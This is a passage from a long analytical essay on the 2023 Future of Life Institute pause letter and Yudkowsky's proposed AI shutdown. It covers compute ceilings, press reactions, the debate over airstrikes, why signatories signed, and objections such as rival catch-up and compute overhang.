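A shutdown might itself slow this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-4, and swapped out its improvements to see how much compute each had saved. They estimate that at small scale, all the improvements between 2012 and 2023 add up to less than a 100-fold saving, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold. They argue that most of the difference comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In their experiments, the advantage of transformers over an older type of network grew with the amount of compute used.

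If they are right, labs barred from training large models will miss many of the gains. A 100-fold saving over 11 years gives a *T* of about 20 months. The ceiling would then need to fall only 64-fold in ten years, but I would not want a regulator to rely on this.

The experiments used up to about 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³. Epoch AI's 2026 article also argues that much recent progress comes from better training data, some of it written by stronger models, and a lab can keep improving its data without a large cluster.

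Yudkowsky did not ask for any limit on research into better methods, but his ceiling on compute cannot work for long without one. Barnett expects that governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months, and MIRI's later treaty proposals include them. Barnett writes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if efficiency kept improving until one consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Labs might also learn to spread one large training run across many small clusters, each legal on its own.

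Meanwhile, by Epoch AI's count, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Had governments adopted the ceiling in March 2023 and halved it every 8 months, it would have fallen about 45-fold by the end of November 2026. At the fivefold rate, the largest runs grew about 365-fold in the same period. Governments would now have to shrink the largest runs by a factor of more than 16,000 to meet that ceiling.

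### The two demands side by side

| | Future of Life Institute letter | TIME article |
|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, loss of control of civilisation | The death of everyone on Earth, as the most likely result of building superhuman AI |
| Duration | At least six months | Indefinite |
| Exit condition | Audited safety protocols, and good grounds for confidence in the effects; no named judge | None beyond being "ready"; no test and no named judge |
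| Who acts | AI labs, or governments if the labs are slow | States, through international agreements |
| Scope | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and large GPU clusters, with a falling compute ceiling |
| Exceptions | No exempt labs; all other AI work continues | None for governments or militaries; perhaps biology |
| Enforcement | A public and verifiable pause, then a government moratorium | Chip tracking, treaties and, if necessary, airstrikes, including on countries outside the agreement |

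The closest Yudkowsky came to giving a condition for ending the shutdown was writing "We are not ready" near the end of the article. He did say what surviving superhuman AI would require, including new scientific insights and probably a kind of AI that is not made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", but he gave no test for deciding when people had learned enough.

Neither the letter nor Yudkowsky's proposal specifies who decides whether AI is safe. If people cannot agree, the letter's pause still ends after six months and the labs can argue that they have done what it asked, while Yudkowsky's moratorium stays in place.

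### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023, the day after the article came out, Fox News correspondent Peter Doocy brought it up at the White House (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). He first asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had released the previous October.

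Doocy then told her that an expert from MIRI predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on his delivery. The next question was "It sounds crazy. But is it?" She answered that the government had a comprehensive process in place, and after a few more exchanges she thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter apologised for turning to a more serious topic, an American detained by Russia.

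Nobody at the briefing mentioned airstrikes, so the reporters were laughing at the prediction and how Doocy put it, not at the remedy. Doocy also called the demand an "indefinite pause", which blurs the difference between what the letter and the article asked for.

Other coverage focused on the use of force. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". Futurism summed up his solution as shutting AI down "by any means necessary", a phrase he had not used, but ended by suggesting that he might be worth listening to. Pirate Wires' *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)* quoted the passages on airstrikes and nuclear risk word for word and refused to pretend he had not written them. A column in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld, *The aliens have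 landed, and we created them* (2023), focused more on whether a shutdown was possible. It counted 32 significant AI models from private companies against three from universities, and suggested that turning them all off would be hard.

Vice was wrong about the threat, since Yudkowsky had not proposed using nuclear weapons on anyone. Its headline is closer to the text, because he did want diplomats to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wanted allied nuclear states to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. His ranking of the two disasters makes sense if AI would kill everyone, as he expects, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Whether the risk of war is worth taking is a separate dispute. But a magazine reader who didn't know his reasoning could easily conclude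 from those two sentences that nuclear threats were part of the plan.

### Lawful force and violence

Yudkowsky answered his critics in two notes on Twitter. In the first, on 30 March, he objected to people who had described his call for a law and a treaty as a call for violence. He argued that all politics rests on force, because people who break a law go to jail, and an effective treaty may lead to sanctions that starve families or to a war. He said George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him that writers should admit this openly, because euphemisms let brutal policies win support without anyone justifying the harm they do. He accepted that people could honestly argue that his treaty was not worth the force involved, and said he had been frank about that force partly to help them do so.

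He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thinks some zoning laws are wrong, and that the state ultimately backs them with guns, but he does not endorse shooting a city councillor who enforces them. He did not claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He also warned that calling a treaty "violence" might encourage actual terrorism.

The argument over the airstrike line came back in 2026. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reported that, according to a criminal complaint, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI chief executive's house and then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. A few days earlier, somebody had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre project. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the AI engineer John Alioto argued that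 the line was violent rhetoric and had helped create this moment. The podcaster Shapira, who was debating him, completely disagreed.

In his first note, Yudkowsky rules out attacks like these about as clearly as he could, even giving the example of the councillor. Alioto's causal claim depends on what the attackers had read and how they understood it. Yudkowsky distinguished lawful from unlawful force in a later note, not in the magazine, so many people who know the airstrike line have probably never seen the distinction.

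### Countries that never signed

In the second note, on 31 March, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not suggested nuclear strikes and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. He meant that if a country outside the agreement builds a data centre that might kill everyone, the allies should be willing to destroy it with conventional weapons, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate. The risk of nuclear exchange in his article was that the other side would start one.

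He thought it was important to announce this well in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believe that large training runs could kill their entire populations, and Russia starts building a large cluster. They will not want to let Russia finish it, whatever Russia threatens. If Russia expects them to back down and they do not, the result is a war that neither side intended. Yudkowsky blamed this kind of misunderstanding for the start of both world wars. The three countries should therefore be explicit, even if they are wrong about the danger, because avoiding the war depends on Russia knowing what they will do.

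Some critics objected instead that bombing a country that never joined an agreement goes well beyond normal international practice. Most international agreements, including the one against the spread of nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. When a member breaks one, the others usually respond with sanctions or by withdrawing their own commitments. Yudkowsky agreed that a policy of bombing non-signatories would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Without that strike, he wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

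Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor shows that a state can destroy a dangerous facility abroad without starting a major war, but it is otherwise a poor precedent for enforcing an AI shutdown. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, so the strike was not a case of enforcing a treaty on a country that had refused to sign it. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, but Russia, Yudkowsky's example of a country that refuses to sign, could. Historians disagree about whether the strike slowed Iraq's weapons programme or sped it up by driving it into secrecy.

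The concession weakens his first note, in which he defended the proposal as lawful force, like police enforcing a law. A country that never signed the treaty has not broken it, and the UN Charter forbids states to attack each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, which Russia could veto. The allies could claim self-defence, but they would have to argue that the danger was imminent, and Yudkowsky himself says that nobody can calculate the critical thresholds. His distinction between a government's airstrike and a Molotov cocktail still holds, but it does not make the airstrike lawful.

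His defenders can reply that force would rarely be necessary. If the United States and China both agreed to a shutdown, most other countries would probably give in to diplomacy or sanctions long before anyone launched an airstrike. This is plausible for small countries that depend on trade with both, but much less so for Russia.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any of this was likely. He called the proposal a horrible last resort and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options. He thought a plan that needed every country to sign voluntarily would be impossible, so he wanted the threat against countries outside the agreement. With it, a coalition of nuclear states that had decided they did not want to die could go ahead even if Russia refused to join.

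## What the signatories wanted, and what they said six months later

Yudkowsky asked governments for a shutdown that he did not expect them to impose. Most of the signatories who have explained why they signed were about as doubtful that anyone would agree to the pause. They signed mainly to get other people's attention, and some of them disagreed with much of the letter.

### A survey of early signatories

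For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked early signatories in April and May 2023 why they had signed. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before the letter was published, but hardly anyone had asked for their views, except those of a few famous people.

The students emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, and then nearly every early signatory at MIT, where their own addresses would get past spam filters. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

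This was a paper for a university course, and Struckman and Kupiec are open about its small, self-selected sample. The 37 people in it were about one in 800 of the letter's eventual signatories. FLI had picked many of the early signatories for their expertise, so they may not resemble the tens of thousands who signed later. By late April it was also fairly clear that no lab was going to pause, and people who had hoped for a pause in March could easily have remembered themselves as more sceptical than they had been. Their comments on the letter's wording are more reliable, because the wording had not changed.

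Almost none of the respondents said they had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the most extreme fears expressed in the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, was closer to the typical respondent. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, but that on average its sentiment matched his own.

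### What they hoped their names would do

Struckman and Kupiec found four overlapping motives. The most widely shared was a wish to slow down, since everyone who replied thought AI development was moving too fast. Rosman said that engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and revise it, but that with AI there might be a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right". Yudkowsky makes nearly the same argument, but he expects that future, while Rosman raised it only as a possibility. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, called the industry's habits bad engineering and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things".

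Some signatories wanted to give companies an excuse to be careful. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely partly because no company trusted the others to join in. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". For example, a manager who wanted another month of testing could point to the letter without seeming timid. Perilli did not believe this would work. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver artificial general intelligence would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in their way.

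Others were writing to governments. Winfield said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Phillip Isola, who works on machine learning at MIT, was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving. He expected it to mess up the regulation, but thought this was better than ignoring the problem. John Edwards of Aston Business School said governments generally understand technology only as a source of tax revenue.

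The last motive was to alert the public. Vardi had objections to the letter but valued it as the first public statement by many technology leaders that AI is too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in unfamiliar situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the pause failed.

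These signatories also wanted very different things to happen next. James Koppel, a software researcher who worries most about extinction, thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such an AI. That position is much closer to a shutdown than to a six-month pause. Perilli wanted outsiders to be able to examine a model's training data and methods, but he did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing.

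Vardi disagreed with the letter, but that did not mean he wanted a milder policy. He told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us" and talked about convincing phishing emails and the loss of white-collar jobs, though he was also one of three contributors who, with varying confidence, raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons.

Many of the fears in the survey had little to do with models beyond GPT-4. Rosman worried about criminals cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping, and Winfield about the treatment of the Kenyan workers who screen violent content for technology companies. Others mentioned people becoming too attached to chatbots, or the power of a handful of firms. Stopping the next training run would have done little about most of these problems, because GPT-4 was already on sale and the letter let companies keep selling it. Vardi said of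 AI-written phishing that the horse had already left the stable. For someone with these worries, publicity and regulation mattered more than the pause.

### The better-known signatories

Soon after signing, Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he wanted to alert the public and speed up laws and treaties, and that there was only a slim hope of the companies slowing down. He would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier. He did not think GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He was more worried about what careless or malicious people might do with such systems and their successors, and about power becoming concentrated in a few companies or countries. He also distanced himself from much of "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the distant future, because risks are less certain the further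 away they are.

Bengio agreed with Yudkowsky that six months was too short. At a press conference with FLI, he said it "is not going to be enough" but that "we have to start somewhere". Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, covered the event in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). In his own article he compared the pause to climate policy, where people do not give up just because each measure is inadequate. The comparison suits harms that build up gradually, such as disinformation, better than a single irreversible failure, where a small measure helps only if the extra time makes the failure less likely.

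Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a persistent critic of language models, wrote on the day the letter came out that he had no hand in drafting it and that there were "things to fuss over", including how anyone could tell whether a system was more powerful than GPT-4. In a later post, he wrote that he had never thought the moratorium had a realistic chance and had signed because it was time for people to speak up together. He thought the letter exaggerated how close artificial general intelligence was, and said he held his nose on that point. The text was final by the time he saw it, and perhaps 30 significant people had already signed.

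Marcus would have preferred the proposal he had written a month earlier with the Canadian member of parliament Michelle Rempel Garner. They wanted a temporary ban on the wide release of such systems, but not on research, until regulators could demand evidence of safety as they do for medicines. This was almost the reverse of the letter's pause. According to Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023), Marcus signed the letter out of concern about misinformation and feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 American election a "train wreck". His own proposal fit this main worry better, because existing chatbots could already produce misinformation. He signed the letter anyway because he wanted a coalition that included people he often disagreed with, such as Elon Musk.

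Stuart Russell was more concerned about losing control of AI. Struckman and Kupiec recount that he asked the AI researcher Sébastien Bubeck whether GPT-4 had developed internal goals and was using them to choose its answers. Bubeck replied, "We have no idea."

At a technology conference in France in June 2023, Musk said he had not thought anyone would actually agree to the pause but had wanted to say "for the record" that he thought there should be one. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) also reported his view that AI would most likely turn out well, though a catastrophe was possible. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that year to compete with OpenAI, as PBS noted in its coverage of his lawsuit against OpenAI. At the trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed xAI when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an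 open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of others had signed it too, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. He could have sincerely wanted everyone to pause while still competing until they did, but readers in March 2023 would have weighed his signature differently if they had known about xAI.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti in September that his key goal had been to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should continue at full speed. He thought many were anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He also said he had never expected an immediate pause. Musk and Tegmark both spoke after the labs had failed to pause, so their statements are weaker evidence of what they first expected than Bengio's, which he wrote while the letter was still new. Tegmark's account does fit the letter's wide range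 of concerns, though.

### Signing a text one disputes

Vardi rejected almost every line of the letter but signed it to signal that the market should not decide the future of AI. Yudkowsky called its moratorium "an improvement on the margin" but did not sign, because he treated a signature as vouching for what the letter told the public. Neither based his decision on how much of the text he agreed with.

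In TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that he believed "we are past the point of playing political chess about a six-month moratorium". "Political chess" fairly describes what many signatories were doing. They backed a request they thought was unrealistic because they expected it to influence other people.

An open letter gets its force from the number and variety of its signatories. If everyone with a serious objection had refused to sign, this one would have lost Marcus, Vardi, Baeza-Yates and quite possibly Koppel. Koppel said the aim was to get as many people as possible on board with some common ground. His views were among the closest to Yudkowsky's of anyone in the survey, but he accepted a weaker text to get more signatures.

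The drawback is that readers see the names without the reservations. Anyone who found Vardi on the list would naturally have assumed that he agreed with the letter. Struckman and Kupiec did their survey partly because the public had put nearly all the signatories into one "letter supporter" category. Yudkowsky could refuse to sign and publish his own view in a magazine, but most of the people surveyed had no such platform. A professor little known outside the field could, in practice, either sign an imperfect letter or have almost no public voice on the subject.

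### September 2023

When the six months ended on 22 September, no lab had paused on the letter's terms and no government had imposed a pause. OpenAI had said in March that it was not training GPT-5, but it was waiting for its own reasons, with no commitment and nobody checking, so it had not done what the letter asked.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". Gizmodo (2023) wrote that the work had abruptly sped up, as OpenAI released new capabilities and Meta and Amazon moved resources into AI. It compared the supposed pause to a starting gun.

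Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that many company leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a "race to the bottom", so "no company can pause alone". He was talking about the labs that the letter had asked to act first. Yudkowsky had described much the same trap in March.

Tegmark still wanted a pause, but he no longer specified six months. He said that models more powerful than the existing ones should wait until they could meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". He told Albergotti that he wanted an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it. Albergotti asked whether that would be too late, since a dangerous AI would already exist by the time anyone tested it. Tegmark answered that governments don't wait for the finished product in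 biology either, and closely control even research on dangerous viruses.

When the six months were up, the Future of Life Institute asked for registration of large accumulations of compute, rigorous audits of powerful systems, and licences for deployment. To get a licence, a developer would have to prove that its system was safe, secure and ethical, which matches the letter's general rule about the burden of proof. But a lab could still train a model and use it internally without a deployment licence, and if Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence could kill everyone before its developer applied for one.

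FLI also published statements from eight prominent signatories. None of them asked to extend the pause or start a new one. Bengio called the "groundswell of alarm" the correct reaction and praised governments for their openness. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved to see public officials working faster. Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, wanted creators to be accountable for the harm their systems cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI to an approaching fleet of alien spaceships and warned that people might lose control of the planet within a few years, but he too asked only for safe development. FLI chose whom to quote, so these statements are a poor guide to what the other 30,000 signatories thought. They do suggest that the letter's leading supporters were now focused on regulation rather than a pause.

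FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, had moved in the same direction. He told Axios that Britain's November summit on AI safety was now the best chance of "slowing down" AI, which the reporter called a subtle reframing of his original goal. Aguirre thought it critical that China play a leading role at the summit. He dismissed the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies as "not nearly up to the task" and hoped Congress would pass a law in 2024, but it did not.

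### What the letter changed

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, said the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It pointed out that since March the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings, and the White House had called emergency meetings. Tegmark told The Guardian that the letter had had more impact than he expected and had made it socially acceptable to voice alarm about AI.

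These events followed the letter, but they had other causes. The European Commission had proposed its AI law in 2021. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave politicians plenty of reason to hold hearings, and in the spring Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, who did not support the pause, left Google to warn about the technology. Nobody can say how many of the hearings and meetings would have happened without the letter.

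The best independent support for the organisers comes from Axios, which judged that the letter had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI and that the resulting debate had deepened public unease. This is a reporter's assessment, with no comparison to separate the letter's influence from that of other events that year. In the same article, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with AI developers.

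Some of the letter's effects are easier to trace. It came up in the White House briefing room the day after it appeared, and Russell later gave evidence to the Senate. His *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a December Senate forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", drew on his July testimony to a Senate subcommittee and thanked the Senate for its serious, bipartisan engagement. The forum's title shows how respectable the subject had become by the end of the year. But Russell had worked in AI for more than 40 years, and the Senate might well have asked for his views even if he had never signed the letter.

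The polls are good evidence that many people agreed with the signatories, but they do little to show that the letter persuaded them. In the Future of Life Institute announcement, Aguirre said 80% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, and Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* said two-thirds of American adults wanted regulation of generative AI. Tegmark cited a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause. None of them gave a figure from before the letter, and even if support had risen, the cause could have been people trying ChatGPT.

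It is just as hard to tell whether the letter made companies more careful. Reiner told Struckman and Kupiec that nobody could know whether the labs would otherwise have moved even faster, but he believed they had slowed down. He said this only about a month after the letter came out, and the reports from September suggest that they had not.

Marcus was the least satisfied of the eight signatories FLI quoted. In the spring he had written that politicians in Washington had clearly got the message. By September he saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and complained that no new laws had passed. He presumably meant in the United States, because China already had an approval process for chatbots. Aguirre cited that process as proof that governments can slow the release of AI when they want to.

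## Objections in 2023 to the pause and to the shutdown

Marcus and Vardi signed the pause letter despite partly disagreeing with it, but many other people would not support a halt of any length. Some thought the letter's drafters and Yudkowsky were worrying about the wrong things, while others took the risk of extinction seriously but expected a halt to increase it. Several of their objections are minor for a six-month pause but serious for a shutdown.

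### Present harms and speculative ones

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, answered the letter on the day it came out, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (AI Snake Oil, 2023). They agreed that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs are three of the main risks of AI. But they thought the letter presented a speculative version of each risk and left out the version already hurting people.

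On propaganda, they argued that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread, and they worried more about people trusting wrong answers. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they doubted that GPT-4's exam scores revealed much about its usefulness at work, and expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies. Some of the people who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour. On safety, they pointed out that users had already tricked almost every chatbot into leaking confidential details, and warned that hackers could make AI assistants reveal personal data or shut down systems. None of these problems requires a model stronger than GPT-4, so the pause would not have helped.

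They also accused the drafters of "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing it criticises. They thought this helped AI companies by making their tools seem otherworldly and giving them an excuse to keep their models secret.

The letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, made a similar complaint in a statement against the letter, published two days after it came out. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* (2023) quotes them as agreeing with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. In a passage that Axbom (2023) reposted, they argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people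 to trust ChatGPT uncritically and to blame the software for what its builders do. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a summary from the research institute that Gebru founded, asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Tegmark told Reuters that by citing people, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) claimed only that they endorsed the sentence they were cited for. This defence does not work here because the footnote belongs to the letter's opening sentence, about AI with "human-competitive intelligence", and the four authors objected to that phrase, among other things.

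The Future of Life Institute gave a better answer in its FAQ, where it acknowledged that AI of any capacity causes discrimination, misinformation and other harms. It said that these harms and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the letter also cites, fits neither camp, because she thinks AI could worsen risks such as nuclear war and climate change without ever reaching human-level intelligence.

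But Kapoor and Narayanan's point was about attention, and politicians can only deal with so much at once. If existential risk had "sucked up the oxygen", as Kapoor and Narayanan argued, it does not help much that concern about it is logically compatible with concern about present harms. The pause itself was the letter's weak point, because its other requests, such as audits and liability for harm, would have helped with present harms too.

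Yudkowsky never offered the shutdown as a cure for misinformation or low wages, so the objection works against him only if extinction is very unlikely, which Kapoor and Narayanan did not argue in any detail in their reply. Their practical point applies to him more directly. They wrote that AI is poorly suited to containment because models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the cost is falling fast and the know-how is widespread. A model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. The largest training runs were still easy to find in 2023, but the 2026 estimates of how fast training is getting more efficient strengthen this objection to a halt that must last decades.

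The charge of hype has weakened as models have improved, and the two critics no longer rely on it. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, and said this was "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Electricity changed almost every industry, so their later view is compatible with a great deal of progress in AI.

### Rivals would catch up

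Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, discussed both the pause and the shutdown in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason* (2023). In a comment on the post, Henry Kautz called it wishful thinking to expect a government moratorium to end after six months. He predicted years of lost funding for AI research in the United States and Europe "while China kept charging ahead".

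FLI had replied to the worry about rivals catching up that six months was too short for anyone to do so. It added that nobody "wins" by developing AI they may be unable to control. The first reply holds only if the leader is more than six months ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander described a "surgical pause" that takes this into account. If the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. By that rule, the leader could probably have paused for six months in 2023 and kept its lead, but any country that halted for 30 years would lose its lead to rivals outside the halt.

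Alexander was summarising a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023, as the letter's six months were ending. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause.

The most discussed entry was Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), which argued that a worldwide pause was very unlikely because each country would gain so much by refusing to sign or by cheating. She was not reassured by the ban on chemical weapons, because she thought advanced AI would be far more useful. If only some countries paused, she expected the researchers who cared least about safety to start working for labs in other countries, remotely if necessary. She also expected governments outside the pause to try to get ahead, and their progress to limit how long the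 pause could last.

She later added that she would oppose a worldwide pause even if it were possible, because she thought enforcing one would take global institutions powerful enough to make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. This part of her objection does not concern China and applies almost entirely to the shutdown.

David Manheim, who favoured a pause, answered that countries had successfully banned human cloning and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that most treaties do some good without fully achieving their aims, and that none has led to global tyranny. But the debate convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued. Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties normally fail when countries don't sign them or don't keep to them. *Muddling along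 is more likely than dystopia* makes the similar point that regulating one industry has not stopped technological progress in all the others.

These precedents help less the longer a halt lasts, because AI training may become more efficient. Making ozone-destroying chemicals in bulk takes an industrial plant. If inspectors of AI training have to look for single computers, they will need far more intrusive powers than any of these treaties gave them, and the worry about tyranny becomes more reasonable.

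Belrose also put the burden of proof on people who want a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies. A LessWrong commenter on Belrose's essay replied that most technologies have basically no chance of causing a catastrophe. The commenter thought the real crux was whether other countries would join a moratorium.

By 2026 there was at least a new argument that China might accept a pause. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to a pause because China was catching up in computing and chipmaking. Another replied that China still lagged behind the United States in both, and so had more reason to accept a mutual pause now than it would in two years. The second reader's argument makes sense if China expects to close the gap. If China expects to stay behind, it has no reason to hurry, and if it does not trust inspections, it may refuse either way. Neither reader had evidence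 of what the Chinese government wants.

### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is unused capacity that builds up during a halt. Chipmakers keep improving their chips, but nobody is allowed to use them for larger training runs. If the halt ends suddenly, labs can use several years of improvements at once.

Belrose wrote that the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would double four times during a ten-year halt, and a lab with $100 million to spend on a training run could then buy 16 times as much training as before. Without a halt, the lab would reach that level in four steps, and researchers would have about 2.5 years at each step to study the new models and fix what went wrong. Epoch AI's more recent estimate, growth of 49% a year since 2023, makes the jump after a halt larger.

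| Length of halt | Compute per dollar at the end, doubling every 2.5 years | Compute per dollar at the end, growing 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 times | 1.22 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 7 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 54 times |

Belrose used this against one of Yudkowsky's arguments. She quoted his view that the real danger comes from having to get AI right on "the first sufficiently-critical try", and agreed that such a situation would be terrible. But she thought it would arise only if AI improved suddenly. When each model is only a little stronger than the last, people can use well-tested models to help align the next one. A halt that ended in a jump could therefore create the problem Yudkowsky wants to avoid.

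Belrose also doubted that researchers would make good use of the time. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory, and MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed. Belrose expected another "winter" if researchers could test their ideas only on models up to the level of GPT-4. Her prediction seems too strong for a six-month pause, since GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks and outsiders had hardly begun to study it. Her objection is more serious for a shutdown, especially if the hardest problems appear only in stronger models.

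In *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts, 2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argued that an overhang matters only if somebody suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and the labs can then catch up with where they would have been without it. He doubted that they could catch up completely, because a lab learns from each training run how to do a larger one. He advised thinking about how a ceiling ends, and perhaps raising it gradually.

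For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger then searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a precedent, meaning a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid growth back to the old trend. The closest match he found was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, but engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed, though the record never quite returned to its earlier trend.

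Heninger concluded that overhang is uncommon and that people should not expect it by default. One reason he gave is that governments rarely lift bans completely. The recombinant DNA moratorium, for example, gave way to strict guidelines. He also thought a ban would drive away investors and talent, and chips would improve more slowly without AI labs to buy them. His search is useful evidence, but few of the technologies he looked at had a key input that was improving as fast as AI chips.

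In the discussion of *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant thought progress in chips depended heavily on demand from the leading labs. Another called this completely implausible, because video games had paid for the hardware in the first place and people would want more and more chips to run existing models. That reply is good if existing models stay on sale, as the letter intended, but weaker for Yudkowsky's shutdown, since he wanted to close the large clusters that run those models.

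On Belrose's figures, a six-month pause would create an overhang of about 15%, which is tiny next to the roughly seventyfold difference in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Labs could also have kept buying chips during the pause. At the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 in six months, which is noticeable but still far less than the increase between generations of models.

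A shutdown would avoid a jump only if it held. If it collapsed after ten years, labs would have 16 times the compute per dollar, as well as any better training methods that researchers had found in the meantime. If those methods halved the compute needed every eight months, the two gains together would make $100 million go about 500,000 times as far. The real figure would probably be much lower, because both would improve more slowly without large clusters, but even a small fraction of 500,000 would be an enormous jump.

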